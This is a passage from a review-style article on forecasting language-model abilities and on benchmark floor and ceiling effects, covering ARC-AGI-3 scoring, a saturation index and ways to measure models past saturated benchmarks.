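where C is the amount of computation and A and α are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. This has the same form as the accuracy curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived in 2023, with computation in place of the number of parameters. The formula predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

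In 2023, Wei asked whether researchers could forecast a large model's loss and then convert it into an accuracy score. Krajewski and colleagues tried two versions of this, which missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average because errors in the first step carried over into the second. A formula that predicted accuracy directly, without forecasting loss first, missed by 1.5 points. However, when they fitted this formula, they left out every model that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so it can't show when a model will leave the floor.

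A forecast can also use more information than a single average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict how accuracy would change during the rest of a training run, using the scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true later losses. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network and past scores, and about 10% from the token probabilities.

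This is a different problem from predicting a large model's performance from small models, because the network's input includes the start of the run. Also, all 66 tasks were classification tasks, so the results don't show that the method would work on long answers, where exact string match causes the most trouble.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to measure progress in models that can't yet solve a problem by testing how well they predicted each next token of an expert's solution. The expert could be a person or a stronger model. A model may assign a high probability to a crucial step long before it can produce the whole solution. From early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast accuracy after about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points,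 compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computation, but the new measure had the smallest error on only five of the ten.

This kind of measure comes closest to meeting Wei's condition because it changes smoothly and helps predict the real score. But on hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the measure, not accuracy.

Wu and Lo tried more directly to forecast a jump. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. They report that this captured the later rise on three datasets. But they had located each threshold by eye on the full curve, which a forecaster would not have. Predicting how far a score will rise is easier than predicting when it will leave the floor, and there is still little evidence that the timing can be predicted.

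### Looking inside the model

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that neither a sudden nor a gradual rise in scores can settle whether a language model's ability is emergent. They use "emergence" in a stricter sense, taken from the study of complex systems. A physicist can predict much of a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure, without following every molecule. On their view, an ability is emergent only if a similarly compact description of the model's internal workings explains the behaviour without the details of individual parameters.

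For addition, suitable evidence might be a mechanism inside the model that tracks carried digits. Berti and colleagues, who adopt this standard, would ask whether the mechanism's activity follows the model's performance and whether altering the mechanism changes the answers. Krakauer and colleagues require strong evidence because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human text and may produce an impressive answer by skilfully recombining that text, without any new internal organisation.

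Their standard applies to a different question from the one Wei and colleagues asked in 2022. Someone who wants to know whether the next model will have a dangerous ability needs a forecast, which can fail whether or not the ability has a neat internal mechanism. But a better metric can't show whether a model has acquired a new way of working. Researchers have begun to find suitable mechanisms for a handful of abilities, but Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 on the 2022 list haven't been tested in this way.

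## What happens when models reach the top of the scale?

In 2026, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from the floor to the ceiling in about six months. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March. It consists of 135 small puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so players must work out the rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two of the roughly ten untrained people who tried each game finished it. When the benchmark launched, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

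By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

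### How much of the rise came from the metric?

Each game has several levels. An unfinished level scores zero, and a finished one scores

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. The benchmark's paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defends squaring the ratio of human to model actions as a penalty for inefficient play. Without squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions would earn 50%.

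Squaring pushes low scores towards zero. The best launch score in The Decoder's report was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the model's average efficiency (human actions divided by AI actions, or zero for an unfinished level) was at most √0.0037, or about 6%. The true figure was probably lower, because ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human's actions on a level, so no finished level could have an efficiency much below 20%. If that limit applied to the launch tests, the average was at most about 2%.

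Squaring therefore strengthened the floor effect but can't explain the whole rise. Without it, the launch score would still have been at most 6%, and Astra's score on the standard setup would have been at least about 55%.

Another part of the scoring rule also bends the curve. Players must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose a model finishes each level it reaches with probability q, always as efficiently as the human baseline. Its expected score is

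(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's best verified score on its semi-private games was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. These scores and Astra's 62.7% in September correspond to q values of about 7%, 42% and 88%. By July, the score had made only 12% of its rise from March to September, but q had made 43%. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same effect for answers of several tokens, with tokens in place of levels. This calculation is only an illustration, because later levels are harder and models do waste moves. Progress was very fast even when measured by q.

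ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep wasting moves even after they could finish a game. If the pattern holds, most of the rise came from levels that models had previously failed to finish, and the square mattered less than one would expect from the formula. The pattern concerns single levels, so a total over many games can still rise gradually if models learn to solve different games at different times. ARC Prize's plot of Astra's efficiency also leaves out levels that Astra didn't finish, so it can't show how often a model only partly understands a game.

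### Fragile scores at both ends

The order of the models at launch meant very little. The Decoder listed Gemini first with 0.37%, ahead of GPT 5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. By the paper's April revision, Opus led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT 5.4 with 0.20%. ARC Prize had changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, because one lucky run could set too hard a standard, and had raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It estimated that these changes added about half a point to scores, which is trivial for Astra but as much as the best launch model's whole score. More lenient rules can't explain why GPT 5.4's score fell, so the runs or settings may have changed too.

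A model tested on 55 games of five levels each could score 0.36% by completing only the first level of three games, if it did so as efficiently as a person. The paper acknowledges that even random moves can sometimes complete a first level.

The setup affected scores far more than the baseline did. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the adapted setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. A score near zero on the standard setup was therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't solve the puzzles. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups, since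 the standard one compares all models under the same conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

Astra's results on the two setups also show a clear ceiling effect. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
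| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores span 45 points on the standard setup and only 3 on the adapted one. Effort may matter less when a model can keep its earlier reasoning, but scores on the adapted setup are too close to 100% for a large difference to appear.

On the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The cap on the score hides most of that lead, much as official IQ scores hid the differences in raw points in Sansone and colleagues' data.

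### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark allows in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a better kind of model arrives, or it may have faults that hold every model back. The paper mentions SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where OpenAI found that some automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

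To measure saturation, they compare the best model's score with the fifth-best:

index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. For a score s on n items, the usual squared standard error is s(1 − s)/n, and the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of the two models' values. But by default they replace n with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. A 400-item test is then treated as if it had 20 items.

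| Best and fifth-best scores | Items in the test | Items counted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 93% | 400 | 20 | 0.93 |
| 95% and 93% | 400 | 400 | 0.24 |
| 95% and 93% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 30% and 28% | 400 | 20 | 0.98 |

The same pair of scores can therefore count as very highly saturated or as having low saturation, depending on a setting with no obviously correct value. Across the 60 benchmarks studied, counting every item barely changed the order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but it is a weak basis for deciding how many are saturated.

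The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so models stuck around 30% get a higher index than models around 95%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low.

A low index doesn't guarantee that two models differ, either. With all 400 items counted, the gap between 95% and 93% is only 1.2 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of about 2. However, the formula ignores that the models answered the same questions, and comparing their results item by item can reveal a difference that the total scores don't. If the better model solved everything the other solved and eight more questions, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time.

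By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues considered many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent associations with saturation. Longer tests had lower index values, partly because of the formula itself, which lowers the index from 0.93 to 0.70 when a test grows from 400 items to 10,000 and the scores stay the same.

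Many developers keep test questions private so that models can't learn the answers during training. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their benchmarks were private, which is too few to support their conclusion that secrecy doesn't protect a benchmark. Benchmarks written by experts appeared to last longer than others of similar age. One of their examples was ARC-AGI, but in March 2026 The Decoder described its first two versions as effectively saturated.

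### How a ceiling exaggerated a finding

A ceiling can distort research even when the aim isn't to rank the top models. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. One of their questions was whether larger models narrow the performance gap between languages with a lot of text on the web, such as English, and those with much less, such as Marathi.

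Gains are hard to compare when one score is already near the ceiling. Between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 97.5% in English and from 31.9% to 80.2% in Marathi. Marathi gained about nine times as many points, but English had fewer than eight points left to gain. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the gains were 1.2 in English and 2.2 in Marathi, so Marathi's gain was less than twice as large.

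Enevoldsen and colleagues used log-odds, but the ceiling still affected their analysis. About a quarter of their combinations of model and language scored above 90%. With all 46 models, they estimated that the advantage of languages with more text shrank by 0.265 units for each standard increase in model size. They then removed every model that scored 90% or more in English, which left 20 models with no score above 90% in any language. The estimate fell to 0.188, or to 0.205 with a looser cutoff of 95%. They concluded that the ceiling had inflated the original figure by "roughly a quarter to a third" of its value, and that the rest was genuine.

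The smaller effect is still highly significant (p = 0.000014), so larger models do seem to narrow the gap. The size of the correction is less certain because the 20 remaining models are weaker than the others and include few that can reason at length before answering, so some of the fall in the effect may reflect which models remained. Enevoldsen and colleagues did avoid the worse error of deleting only the individual scores above 90%. That would have selected data by its outcome, the kind of mistake that biased estimates in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

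### Measuring past the ceiling

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model performing at its full ability fails an easy hacking test, its developer has some evidence that it can't carry out harder attacks. If the model solves every task, the developer learns only that it is at least as capable as the tasks require. It could be much more capable, so two models with perfect scores may pose very different risks.

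The obvious response is to write harder tests, but that takes time, and scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to place many benchmarks on one scale. Their method uses the S-shaped curve of item response theory, but treats whole benchmarks as if they were single questions. Each model gets one ability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Easy benchmarks can separate weak models, hard benchmarks can separate strong ones, and models tested on both link the benchmarks to each other.

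They fitted these curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. But a steady trend on this kind of scale can't prove that progress itself was steady.

The method assumes that a single number captures a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They used a single number for simplicity, and it predicts many scores fairly well. But several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on programming tasks and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. A combined score can therefore obscure a dangerous strength in one area when a model is weaker in others.

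The top of the scale is also the least certain part. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most of those scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. Joining tests extends the range of measurement only as far as the hardest test on which some models get useful scores.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a way to get more information from saturated benchmarks. Two models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after many mistakes. Both get full marks, but their transcripts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, show the difference.

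The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous period had all solved it. They then tried to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts in which that model had answered saturated questions correctly. In the most successful method, another language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert these judgements into a prediction.

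Across 16 models and four subjects, the mean squared error was 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones had a mean squared error of 1.37, about 5.3 times as high. The ratio was smaller in the original units of ability, where the typical error was about 0.5, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because new models tend to be better than old ones. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant for programming and cybersecurity but not for science or mathematics.

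Without access to the models' reasoning, the method's error roughly tripled in programming and rose by even more in cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because many companies don't show their models' full reasoning to outsiders. Still, with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models in a separate programming test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

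When the researchers applied the method to earlier periods, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests in mathematics and science. The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared and mathematical ability was rising sharply. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the judges underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the new models' long reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length of the transcripts does not fully explain it.
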